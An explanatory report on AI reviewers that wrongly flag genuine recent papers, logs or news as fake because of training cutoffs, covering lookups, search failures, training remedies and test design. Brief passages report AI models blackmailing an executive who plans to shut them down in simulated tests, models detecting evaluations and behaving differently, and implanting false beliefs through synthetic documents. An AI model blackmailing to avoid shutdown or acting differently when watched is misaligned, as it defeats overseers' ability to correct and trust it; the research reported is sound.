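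A checker that can only answer "real" or "fake" has to call a paper fake when it finds no record of it, as CiteAudit's system does. In the corrected audit, 138 references still had no match after a second round of searching, but a manual review concluded that only seven of them (5%) were fabricated. Most of the others were real papers, or material such as blog posts that the indexes don't cover. Some were real works whose entries the software had garbled during extraction.

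Paper indexes are more likely to be missing recent papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study that compares the research taste of language models and people, needed current papers and found that every index lagged on recent preprints. An index only collects records that others have made, so a missing paper may not have been added yet. This delay matters less for a register that distributes the items itself, such as PyPI, because nobody can install a package version from PyPI if it isn't there.

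The items in the third group should go to a person who can look beyond the index, because a second model with a similar cutoff would have the same gap in its knowledge. At a journal, this could be an editorial assistant who checks the publisher's website and, if that fails, asks the authors for a copy. For a log entry, it could be the machine's administrator. The report should list these items separately from the faults, so that an editor doesn't read "could not be checked" as an implied accusation.

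The lookups leave the editor little searching to do. In the earlier example, the editor faced half an hour of searching for a manuscript with 15 post-cutoff references. If the indexes list 12 of them, the remaining three take about six minutes.

### Reference 23, with and without a record

Suppose that reference 23 has a DOI. The software reads the clock and gets 6 December 2026. The paper's date, September 2026, falls between the reviewer's January cutoff and today, so the software looks it up. The DOI leads to the journal's page for the paper, where the title and authors match the manuscript. The page gives 28 August as the date of online publication, but journals often put an article online before the issue it belongs to, so this is not a conflict. The report reads:

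> Reference 23 is confirmed. On 6 December 2026, its DOI led to a paper with the same title and authors in the journal's September 2026 issue.

This verdict covers only the paper's existence. To find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it, someone has to read it.

Now suppose that the entry has no DOI and the indexes haven't caught up. The searches of Crossref and OpenAlex both work, but neither returns the paper. The closest result is a 2024 paper with a similar title by two of the same authors. A reviewer might conclude that the manuscript cites the 2024 paper wrongly or that its authors invented a sequel. Neither conclusion follows, because research groups often give related papers similar titles. The report should read:

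> I could not verify reference 23. I searched Crossref and OpenAlex on 6 December 2026 and found no matching record. The paper is recent, so the indexes may not list it yet. Could you check the journal's September 2026 issue?

The editor's assistant opens the contents page of that issue, finds the paper and changes the verdict to "confirmed". If the complete contents page didn't list the paper, the verdict would become "contradicted", and the editor would ask the authors for a copy before concluding anything about misconduct.

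### How searches go wrong

The simplest failure is that the model doesn't search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, with tests from August 2026 in its latest version) gave four models with built-in search 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, and didn't encourage them to search. According to *Retrieved but Not Read*, the models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it, so they answered up to one in eight from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that *Retrieved but Not Read* tested with its own web search, searched in all 1,747 of its trials on changed facts. Those prompts always stated the date, but Luna is also a newer model, so the date may not explain the difference. Software that runs the lookups itself doesn't depend on the model deciding to search.

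A model that still assumes the year is 2025 might also search for the wrong thing, such as "acoustic leak detection 2025", and never see reference 23. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a wrong date in the query as an example of a failure that occurs before the search returns any pages. The paper's category for such failures includes every badly aimed query, so it doesn't measure wrong years alone.

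Using their built-in search, Kale's four models answered only 61% to 71% of the questions correctly, and most failures came from the wording of the query or the choice of source. The same models reached 85% to 91% when an external Google search pipeline replaced the built-in search. To check a reference, the software can build the query from the title and authors, leave out the year, and compare the year with the search results afterwards.

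Even a good search can end in an outdated answer. In one trial from *Retrieved but Not Read*, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model failed to catch an outdated claim in this trial, but a reviewer with the same belief would also wrongly flag an article that correctly named Lores.

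Answers based only on the short extracts in search results were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The questions in the two groups may have differed, so this doesn't prove that opening pages helps. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page in a list of results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about which club an athlete played for. When the researchers put the page in the prompt, it accepted none. The much smaller Qwen3 8B still accepted eight of 49 with the page in its prompt.

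To see why, the researchers gave three open models a prompt naming an athlete's old club, along with a current page naming the new one. They then measured how strongly each model favoured each club at successive stages of its computation. When a model failed, the page had raised the new club's score but hadn't lowered the old club's score enough. Because the prompt also named the old club, the experiment can't show how much of the resistance came from the model's memory.

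Hu and colleagues found that conflicting pages are the main problem on harder questions. They tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, and search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. Most of the remaining failures of the two best models happened after the search, when other pages distracted the model from the right evidence. Kale's questions were simple lookups, which may be why bad queries mattered more in that study.

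Telling the reviewer to trust the newest page would not solve this. In a controlled test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when it had only the right documents. Adding outdated documents cut that to 64.6%. Adding a mixture of outdated documents and ones that answered a slightly different question, many of them newer than the right ones, cut it to 55.6%. For example, a recent page might give a figure for the United States when the question asks about the whole world. A reviewer that relied on such a page could wrongly "correct" a worldwide figure in a manuscript.

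The search-agent prompt in *EcoGEO* (2026) addresses several of these failures. It supplies the year and date, tells the agent not to let prior knowledge shape the search, and requires at least two rounds of searching and at least two opened pages. An operator could adapt it for checking news claims, but would need to add the third verdict because the prompt doesn't cover searches that find nothing. The HALLMARK tests showed that models with search tools tend to flag a reference after a single empty lookup.

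### When the record has gaps

A reviewer can also trust a record too much. In the study of internet standards that showed how deleted entries can mislead judges, Shah and colleagues compared four judges with a short lookup program that uses no language model and flags a document if the record lists a replacement for it.

The test used 48 cases from the official index in which a newer standard had replaced an older one. Each case had one wrong answer, which cited the old standard after its replacement, and three correct ones. The first correct answer cited the new standard. The second cited the old standard on a date before its replacement. The third cited a different standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some versions also a line from the record giving the cited standard's status. A wrong answer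 counted as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

In each cell of the table, the first number is how many of the 48 outdated citations the reviewer caught. The second is how many false alarms it raised about the 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The incomplete record omits half of the replacements and lists the standards they replaced as in force.

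| Checker | Documents only | With complete record | With incomplete record | Incomplete record plus a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 8 | 48 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 47 / 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 46 / 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 9 | 48 / 4 | 33 / 4 | 41 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 / 6 | 47 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 29 / 1 |
| Plain lookup | – | 48 / 0 | 24 / 0 | 24 / 0 |

With the complete record, no judge did better than the lookup, and two did slightly worse. Gemma missed one outdated citation, and Claude raised four false alarms. With the incomplete record, GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught nine more outdated citations than the lookup, Gemini caught one more, and Gemma caught one fewer. All four caught more from the documents alone, but they also raised more false alarms.

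The judges together missed the 24 deleted replacements 77 times, and these misses were hard to notice because in 75 of them the judges reported nothing. Changing "in force" to the more accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. Gemini caught six of the 24 instead of one, and Gemma still caught none.

The researchers also offered the judges a reason they could give if the record conflicted with the documents or if they couldn't confirm that a standard was current. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 deleted replacements, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Offering a third verdict doesn't ensure that a model will use it. Models may abstain more readily when they have no evidence. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, where the models could answer that they couldn't verify a claim, GLM-5.3-Flash gave a definite verdict on 194 claims from memory and on 385 with search. Even so, 46%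 of the verdicts from memory were wrong. It is safer for the software to assign "could not be checked" whenever a lookup returns no record.

The lookup and the model could also run separately, without the model seeing the record. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, but their counts suggest how it would perform. The lookup would catch the 24 replacements left in the incomplete record, and Gemini, working from the documents, would catch 23 of the other 24. Gemini would also raise six false alarms about updated standards. A person would then have to resolve 29 disagreements between Gemini and the record, 23 of them real faults.

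These results come from a single collection, in which a new standard often repeats the old one's title and much of its abstract. Replacements may be harder to recognise in contracts or regulations. The judges also handled dates well, raising at most three false alarms about the 48 old standards cited before their replacement. In a pilot, the older Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also flagged 43 of these 48 correct ones. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms from 43 to five.

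An appendix describes an earlier trial with Indian rules on rooftop solar power. An AI system had compiled a record of which clause replaced which, and the researchers removed 25% or 50% of the record's links. The test had 42 answers that cited a replaced clause and 42 matching answers that were meant to be correct. Each score is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, averaged over 14 replaced clauses.

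| Links removed | Qwen 2.5 14B with record | Gemma 4 26B with record | Plain lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 21 | 67 |
| 25% | 39 | 14 | 51 |
| 50% | 21 | 4 | 42 |

The lookup scored better every time, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. With half of the links missing, all three checkers caught 42% of the outdated clauses, but Qwen flagged 26% of the supposedly correct answers, Gemma 48% and the lookup 4%.

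However, the answer key was poor. People who checked 40 of its answers agreed with only 23, so some of the false alarms may have been justified. The lookup also had an advantage because it could flag only one kind of problem, while the models could also flag arithmetic or missing rules. When the researchers counted only false alarms about whether a clause was valid, Gemma's deficit with the complete record shrank from 45 points to six. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the trial as descriptive and draw no conclusions from it.

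### Agents and elapsed time

A reviewer needs to check the date more than once during a review that runs for days. Suppose it finds no record of reference 23 on 6 December, and the editor reopens the same session on 20 December. The reviewer should search again, because the indexes may have added the reference in the two weeks since. But it may treat the old result as current unless it accounts for the gap.

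Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this kind of decision. They wrote conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, then varied the time before the user's next question. People judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept 3,016 cases with clear agreement and scored each model by

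(share of needed calls made + share of needless calls avoided) / 2.

Random guessing scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. With timestamps, most models simply made more calls, including needless ones. Six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases, which suggests that the models often ignored them.

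A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Further training on such decisions produced large gains in small open models. All of these models are now old, and current ones may score higher.

Later studies tested how well agents estimate or control the length of their own work. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models from four families expected tasks to take four to seven times as long as they did. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, told newer agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks, with a clock available. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. But in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers examined, Astra appeared to finish the task early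 and then explicitly slept.

The agents also relied on visible time cues to estimate how long a finished run had taken. When the researchers removed those cues from the run's record, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. These tests measure how well agents judge durations, not whether they know the date, so an agent could do badly on them and still handle reference 23 correctly. But they show that an operator shouldn't rely on an agent's own sense of how old a search result is. The software can save the time of each lookup and, after, say, a week, repeat any that found nothing, without asking the model whether enough time has passed.

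## Training models to accept the present date

Some models treat the date as doubtful even when it is in their system prompt, and a developer may be able to correct this through training. Operators can seldom retrain a commercial model, but many fine-tune open ones and risk giving their own reviewers the same problem.

### How Gemini acquires its doubts

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal study of three unwanted traits in Gemini: confusion about the date, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The team wanted to know why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often fails to remove the behaviour.

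To measure date confusion, the team used 800 prompts that each ask for a summary of a document dated 2026. The score is the share of responses in which a second model finds doubt, in either the reasoning or the answer, that the year is 2026. Such doubt counts even if the summary is perfect. The test would miss a model that assumed it was 2024 without saying so.

The team took Gemini 3 Flash as it was after pretraining and fine-tuned copies of it on the same 10,000 prompts, paired with different answers. They drew the prompts at random from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion. They trained one copy on the answers already in that data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They trained the other copies on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Researchers call a model that supplies such answers a teacher and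 the model trained on them a student.

The trait persisted in students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not in those trained on the other three sets. The students' scores broadly followed their teachers', although each student doubted the date less than its teacher did.

This result helps narrow down the explanations for Gemini 3's habit of treating real news as fiction. All the students had the same pretraining, so pretraining text can't be the whole cause. The students also had no reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind had already reported in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. Blair's theory could still be right about an earlier model, which might have learned the habit from too much reinforcement learning and passed it on through its answers.

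### Replacing answers and deleting them

The team next looked for the answers responsible for the date confusion. When they randomly mixed Gemini's answers with OLMo 3's, the confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then picked out the 734 prompts, about 7% of the total, where either model's answer mentioned a date.

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
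|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo 3's answers | Present |
| OLMo 3's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Deleted | OLMo 3's answers | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. A developer who filtered out every answer that mentioned a date would therefore still get a model that doubted the date. A replacement answer shows the student how to treat a date, whereas after a deletion the student has to rely on whatever it learned elsewhere.

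Google DeepMind interprets this to mean that the date prompts are the strongest source of the trait, but that the trait also fits the rest of Gemini's answers so well that it returns even without those prompts. The team considers two explanations. The student may infer from the other answers what kind of assistant would have written them, and that kind of assistant may doubt dates. Or the other answers may contain doubts too mild for a filter to catch. The experiments don't show which is right, and the team still can't identify the exact examples that carry the trait.

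They do count against some other explanations. The prompts were identical, so the choice of prompts can't explain the difference between teachers. Researchers have found that a student can absorb a teacher's traits from answers on unrelated subjects, but only when both models started from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not.

The team also tried other groups of prompts, including 210 where an answer refused the request, 540 where an answer involved role-play and 2,327 where an answer mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. None of these groups affected date confusion more than the team expected. The simulation result is surprising, because a general suspicion of being tested could naturally lead a model to doubt the date. It suggests that a developer has to correct how a model handles dates specifically.

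These results are preliminary because they come from one student model and the team chose the prompt groups by guesswork. The test also covered summaries rather than reviews, so nobody knows whether the student trained on the replaced answers would raise fewer false alarms about references.

Doubting the present date may not be unique to Gemini. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on Qwen3.5-27B and two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader gave no figures and asked the team to release its prompts, which would allow a proper comparison.

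An operator who fine-tunes an open model on a stronger model's answers should first test the stronger model for date confusion. If it has this problem, the operator can have a different model answer the prompts that involve dates, or write those answers by hand.

### Other training methods

Researchers have tested several other methods on related problems, but not on whether a model accepts today's date when told it. The exceptions are year-shifted fine-tuning and weight editing, which van Adrichem and colleagues used to try to change the year a model assumes. These methods usually changed either the year the model stated or the year its verb tenses implied, but not both.

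| Method | What researchers have tested it on | Status as a remedy for date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one year's answers | Which year's facts a model uses | Related evidence only |
| Training on documents about an event | False facts, including some about events after the cutoff | Related evidence only |
| Training on documents about the model itself | Gemini's values and conduct | Proposal |
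| Training to believe a marked part of the prompt | False facts, including some about events after the cutoff | Proposal |

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) studied models that had seen several answers to the same question during pretraining and often gave an outdated one. They built a set of 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, scored highest when they graded its answers against the facts of 2019.

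Researchers tried three ways to make the largest Llama 2 model answer questions as of 2022. The first was a prompt that named the year and included five example questions with answers. The second was to fine-tune the model on 2022 answers to 5,000 questions it already had some chance of getting right, without mentioning any date. The third was to fine-tune it to give the latest answer it knew to each question and state the year of that answer. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

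| Llama 2 70B | Match with 2022 answers | Match with the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted with 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on latest known answers | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning a model on 2022 answers improved its agreement with that year's answers by 62%, but prompting worked almost as well. The model improved no more on test questions that resembled the training examples than on others, so the gain did not come from memorising the training answers. Fine-tuning on answers from random years generally didn't make the model's answers more current.

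The method brings out recent knowledge that a model already has. It might help a reviewer that rejects events from shortly before its own cutoff, as Google's image model did with December 2024. It can't help with reference 23, which is newer than the reviewer's training data.

### Training on documents

A developer can teach a model new information by training it on documents that treat the information as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false facts, so that they could tell an implanted belief from something the model already knew. For each fact, a language model wrote a detailed description of a world where that fact was true, then news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

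Models trained this way used the false facts in related tasks and usually defended them when challenged. Models that got the facts only from a prompt also used them, but often abandoned them under pressure. Some of the facts concerned events after the model's cutoff, such as a false report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The original model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions on such events because the events came after its cutoff. After training, it declined about 20%.

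Training on one event at a time can't keep a citation checker up to date with every new paper. Training documents that describe the model's own situation would be more practical. They could explain that people use a model for a year or more after its training data ends, and show the model looking up an unfamiliar paper instead of calling the paper invented. This is only a proposal, but Google DeepMind has tried something similar with Gemini's character.

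The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented blog posts, emails and research papers in which Gemini showed certain good traits, then on sample conversations in which it showed the same traits. The conversations improved its behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, which differed from the training examples. The documents improved it on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. General ability stayed about the same in the successful runs.

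The team worked on the documents for many weeks before getting a positive result, and their attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. A reviewer could similarly explain, correctly, that its knowledge is out of date and then reject reference 23 anyway.

The model could also overgeneralize from this training. When the team gave Gemini examples of asking for clarification, it began asking for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?". A reviewer trained only on unfamiliar but genuine papers might similarly answer "I cannot know this from memory" for every reference, including those it could identify as wrong. The examples should therefore include older papers and real faults. The team found that mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data also helped preserve the model's other abilities.

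### A trusted part of the prompt

Document training normally requires a new run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any fact in a marked part of its prompt. If this method worked for dates, an operator could update a line such as "Today is 6 December 2026" there each day without retraining the model.

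Researchers wrote false facts on subjects from astronomy to sport and generated documents that treated each one as true. During training, each document followed a tag that contained its fact. The researchers then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without saying where they came from. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

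The method worked less well for events after the model's cutoff, because the model tended to attribute these facts to the prompt. This is a failure if the aim is genuine belief, but it would be harmless in a reviewer, because an editor would not object to a finding that began "According to the date supplied".

Sutradhar and Roger didn't put today's date in the tag. One of their sample answers shows that other facts in the tag don't correct the model's assumption about the date. The tag falsely stated that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The model accepted 1995, assumed that the current year was 2023 and answered 28.

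Sutradhar and Roger also tried the method on a fact about the model's own situation, which is closer to the problem of a reviewer that treats its material as staged. In a simulated office, a larger model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did so in 8 of 120 runs when the tag stated that the mailbox was real and in 13 of 120 runs without that statement, which is no clear difference. They describe the method as a research tool, not something for models in public use.

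### The danger of a gullible reviewer

The main objection to this training is that a model that readily accepts new dates and surprising claims is easier to deceive. The experiments with false facts give this objection some support. Slocum and colleagues asked their trained models to find the falsehood in a passage containing an implanted fact, which is close to a reviewer's task. The models usually failed, except with the least plausible facts.

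Training can also make a model more likely to treat things it never saw in training as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including a made-up mineral called "orrenite", were real or fictional, and measured the probability the models gave to "real".

| Model | Real things | Invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on documents about one false fact (average of 25 models) | 96.3% | 34.3% |
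| Trained to believe the marked part of the prompt | 95.8% | 11.6% |

A citation checker with the same weakness would miss more fabricated papers. But these models learned from falsehoods, and training on true facts might do less damage.

Models trained to trust the tag can be hard to correct as well as easy to mislead. When Sutradhar and Roger twice told the original model that a false fact in the tag was wrong, it still held to the fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained to trust the tag. An operator might struggle to correct such a reviewer if an outdated template gave the date as July 2024.

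But a reviewer that knows the date still has to look up reference 23, so accepting a date is different from accepting a claim. The objection is therefore strong against training a model to believe whatever a document says, but weaker against training it to use a date from its operator. The model should still notice an absurd date, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues trained a model to repeat almost any year in its system prompt.

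A developer could reduce the risk by training the model to compare dates instead of simply accepting them. For instance, two training examples could cite the same September 2026 paper. If the supplied date is 6 December 2026, the model should look the paper up. If the supplied date is 6 June 2026, it should report that the publication date is in the future. A model that accepted every recent paper would fail the second example, and one that rejected every unfamiliar paper would fail the first. This proposal also still needs testing.

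### Trusting one channel only

Another reply to the objection is to have the model trust the date only if it comes through a channel outsiders can't use. Suppose a model reviews a server log on 6 December 2026, and a forger has added the line "Today is 20 December 2026" to make a login dated 8 December look possible. A reviewer that took the date only from its operator's channel would ignore that line and report the login.

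The most detailed designs for such a channel come from work on a different problem: how an AI company could make promises that its models have reason to believe. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a reserved piece of text called an "honesty string". The company would promise never to deceive a model when that text was present. It would also remove the text from outside users' input and train the model to distrust imitations.

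Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the idea into rules for a pair of tags that only designated staff could use. The company would remove the tags, and close imitations, from the output of its internal tools, log every known use and publish a quarterly compliance report. Neither proposal has been tested, and neither is about dates.

If such a channel carried the date, the date would probably need its own tag, because Forethought wants the tags to be rare and a reviewer needs the date with every request. The company can filter input only on a service it controls, so anyone who runs an open model can type the tag themselves. A model would also be more likely to trust a wrong date sent through the channel, so the software would still have to check the date before sending it.

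A channel that never carries false statements would also conflict with testing. An operator who repeats an old review needs to give the reviewer the original date, which is now false. The operator would have to run the test without the channel, and the reviewer might then behave differently than it does in daily use.

A marked channel also doesn't guarantee that the model stays sceptical elsewhere. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. As a sign of doubt, they counted how many of the top ten terms were words such as "false" and "wrong" while the model processed false statements. For statements in the system prompt but outside the tag, which the model had no instruction to believe, the average fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it fell almost to zero.

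An early version trained only on documents often acted on false facts when there was no tag. Adding ordinary questions, answered by the original model, was meant to limit this. A developer who built a trusted channel for the date would need similar examples, including documents that state a false date outside the channel and answers that reject it.

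## Testing a review system for false alarms caused by dates

An operator who adds a date line, a lookup or a newer model needs to know whether the change reduces false alarms in their system, which published scores seldom show. Google DeepMind's 800 prompts, for instance, measure whether a model expresses doubt about the date, not whether it rejects genuine references. A small team can count false alarms directly by giving the reviewer genuine and faulty items from before and after its training cutoff and changing one thing at a time.

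### Choosing the items

Suppose the journal editor wants to test the reviewer with a January 2026 training cutoff. The editor needs about 200 genuine references from before the cutoff and 200 from after it, plus 100 faulty references from each period.

A model's declared cutoff is a poor way to divide test items into earlier and later ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers don't publish cutoffs for this purpose, and that a cutoff may cover only pretraining, while data collected afterwards leaks some newer information. Models also know little about the last months before their cutoffs. The editor could take earlier items from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and later items from April to November 2026, leaving out everything in between. It makes sense to date each item by when the work first became public, since an article published in September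 2026 may have been online as a preprint since 2025.

The team can also test the model's knowledge by questioning it. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers needed false claims about events unknown to GPT-4o-mini, so they first questioned it about 20 events. They kept the eight of which it had no reliable knowledge and dropped the other 12. Such questioning is better for excluding items than for approving them, because models often deny knowledge they have. A single right answer can also be a guess. Pęzik and colleagues occasionally saw correct guesses about events well after a model's knowledge ended.

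Each later item needs an earlier partner of the same type and similar obscurity. If the earlier references are famous papers and the later ones come from small journals, the reviewer may flag more of the later ones because they are obscure. Citation counts are a poor measure of obscurity here, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. Matching by journal and subject is easier and usually good enough.

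The same design works for other kinds of review.

| Review | Genuine later item | Faulty later item |
|---|---|---|
| References | A paper from September 2026 | A similar entry with another paper's DOI |
| Logs | A normal backup in November 2026 | A backup that finishes before it starts |
| Code | A package version from October 2026 | A version number missing from the registry |
| News | A report of a November 2026 election | The same report with the wrong winner |

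### Making faulty items

A team can test a review system by planting errors in recent papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints. Half of the preprints were astrophysics papers from one day in April 2026, and half were machine-learning papers from one day in July. Both days were after the training cutoff of every model in the study. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. For citations, a subtle error was a slightly misquoted value from the cited paper, and a blatant one was a reversal of that paper's conclusion.

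Each faulty copy normally had only four errors, so that it would resemble a real paper. The reviewers also received a clean copy of every paper, which the researchers used to count false positives. Most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Because the study had no papers from before the training cutoffs, it can't show whether dates caused any of the false positives. To test that, an editor would need to add a set of earlier papers, made in the same way.

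The faulty references should include 50 with visible faults and 50 with hidden faults in each period. A visible fault can be found in the manuscript itself, such as two entries that give different years for the same paper. A hidden fault can be found only by looking up the reference, such as an invented paper with a plausible title. A reviewer without a search tool should report visible faults and put items with hidden faults on its "To look up" list.

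### Running the test

The editor runs all 600 references three times, first with no date, then with the date, and finally with the date plus a lookup. The second run should add only "Today is 6 December 2026", because with a longer instruction the team couldn't tell which line had helped. The team can test the full instruction in a separate run. Nothing else should change between runs, because Kim and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could change a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

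The no-date run may still contain a date, because a chat template or commercial service can add one. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the system prompt of Anthropic's claude.ai reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 for a model with a November 2024 cutoff. If the team can't remove such a date, the comparison measures only the effect of the date line the team adds.

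All three runs should take place close together and use the same supplied date. When Kim and colleagues sent identical inputs to models with the same names in May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict both times on 90% of the inputs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 75%. In GPT-5.1 runs that took place close together, only about one verdict in 150 changed.

The test items should also go through the same software as real submissions, with no label identifying them as tests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, notes in a report on monitoring AI systems that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in normal use.

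For every item, the team records whether the reviewer reported a fault, asked for a lookup or passed it, along with the stated reason.

### Reading the false alarms

The figures in this example are illustrative. They count genuine references that the reviewer reported as faulty.

| Run | Earlier items | Later items |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 8 of 200 (4%) | 62 of 200 (31%) |
| Date | 8 of 200 (4%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
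| Date and lookup | 4 of 200 (2%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |

Without a date, the rate rises by 27 points across the cutoff. The usual margin for a 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points either way, so the true difference is probably between 20 and 34 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that simple formulas like this one can fail with fewer than a few hundred items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate in a small test. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates also gives 20 to 34 points, so the simple formula does no harm here.

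With 50 genuine items in each period, and 2 false alarms in one and 15 in the other, the confidence interval for the difference in false alarm rates would run from about 12 to 40 points. A test of that size could detect a problem this large but would give only a rough estimate of its size.

These calculations treat every reference as independent, but a reviewer that decides a whole manuscript is staged might flag ten references at once. As a result, 200 references from 20 manuscripts provide less information than 200 from 200 manuscripts. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their uncertainty from whole papers. The editor can reduce the problem by spreading the references over as many manuscripts as possible.

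The gap in false alarms between items from before and after the cutoff could have arisen because the reviewer assumed the wrong date, failed to recognise the papers, or reacted to some other difference between the two sets. The date run is more informative because it uses the same items and changes only one line. In that run, false alarms about later items fall from 62 to 18, or by 22 percentage points.

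For this comparison, the team needs to count the verdicts that changed. Suppose that 48 false alarms disappeared and four new ones appeared. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for comparing the same items under two conditions, would then run from 15 to 28 percentage points of improvement. For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the results, because they tend to be too narrow.

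The wrong date therefore explains most, but perhaps not all, of the excess in this example. The later rate is still 5 points above the earlier one, with an interval from almost zero to 10 points. The team should read the reasons the reviewer gave for the 18 remaining alarms. If most are versions of "I can find no trace of this paper", the remaining problem is that the reviewer doesn't recognize the papers, and the small gap in the lookup run suggests that checking records would fix it.

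The number of false alarms in daily work depends on how many recent items the reviewer sees, so the test can't predict it alone. A manuscript with 25 earlier and 15 later references, all genuine, would produce on average 25 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.31 ≈ 5.7 false alarms without the date and 25 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.09 ≈ 2.4 with it. A manuscript that cites only older work would produce the same number with or without the date.

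### Catching a reviewer that has stopped checking

A fall from 62 false alarms to 18 could also mean that the reviewer now accepts almost anything recent, which genuine items alone can't show. The next table compares two imaginary reviewers on later items. Both are given the date but have no lookup.

| Later items | Careful reviewer | Reviewer that has stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, reported as faulty | 18 of 200 | 18 of 200 |
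| Visible faults reported | 42 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Hidden faults sent for lookup | 44 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The reviewer on the right reports 9% of the genuine items and 10% of the visible faults, so its reports are almost useless. An operator who tested only genuine papers would give both reviewers the same score.

Simply counting flags can also make a good change look harmful. Suppose that the careful reviewer reports 34 of the 50 hidden faults when it isn't given the date, but its only reason for 31 of them is "future date". When given the date, it reports four and sends 44 for lookup. The count drops by 30, but 31 of the original flags were right only by luck. The team should therefore follow Shah and colleagues and count a catch only when the stated reason matches the fault.

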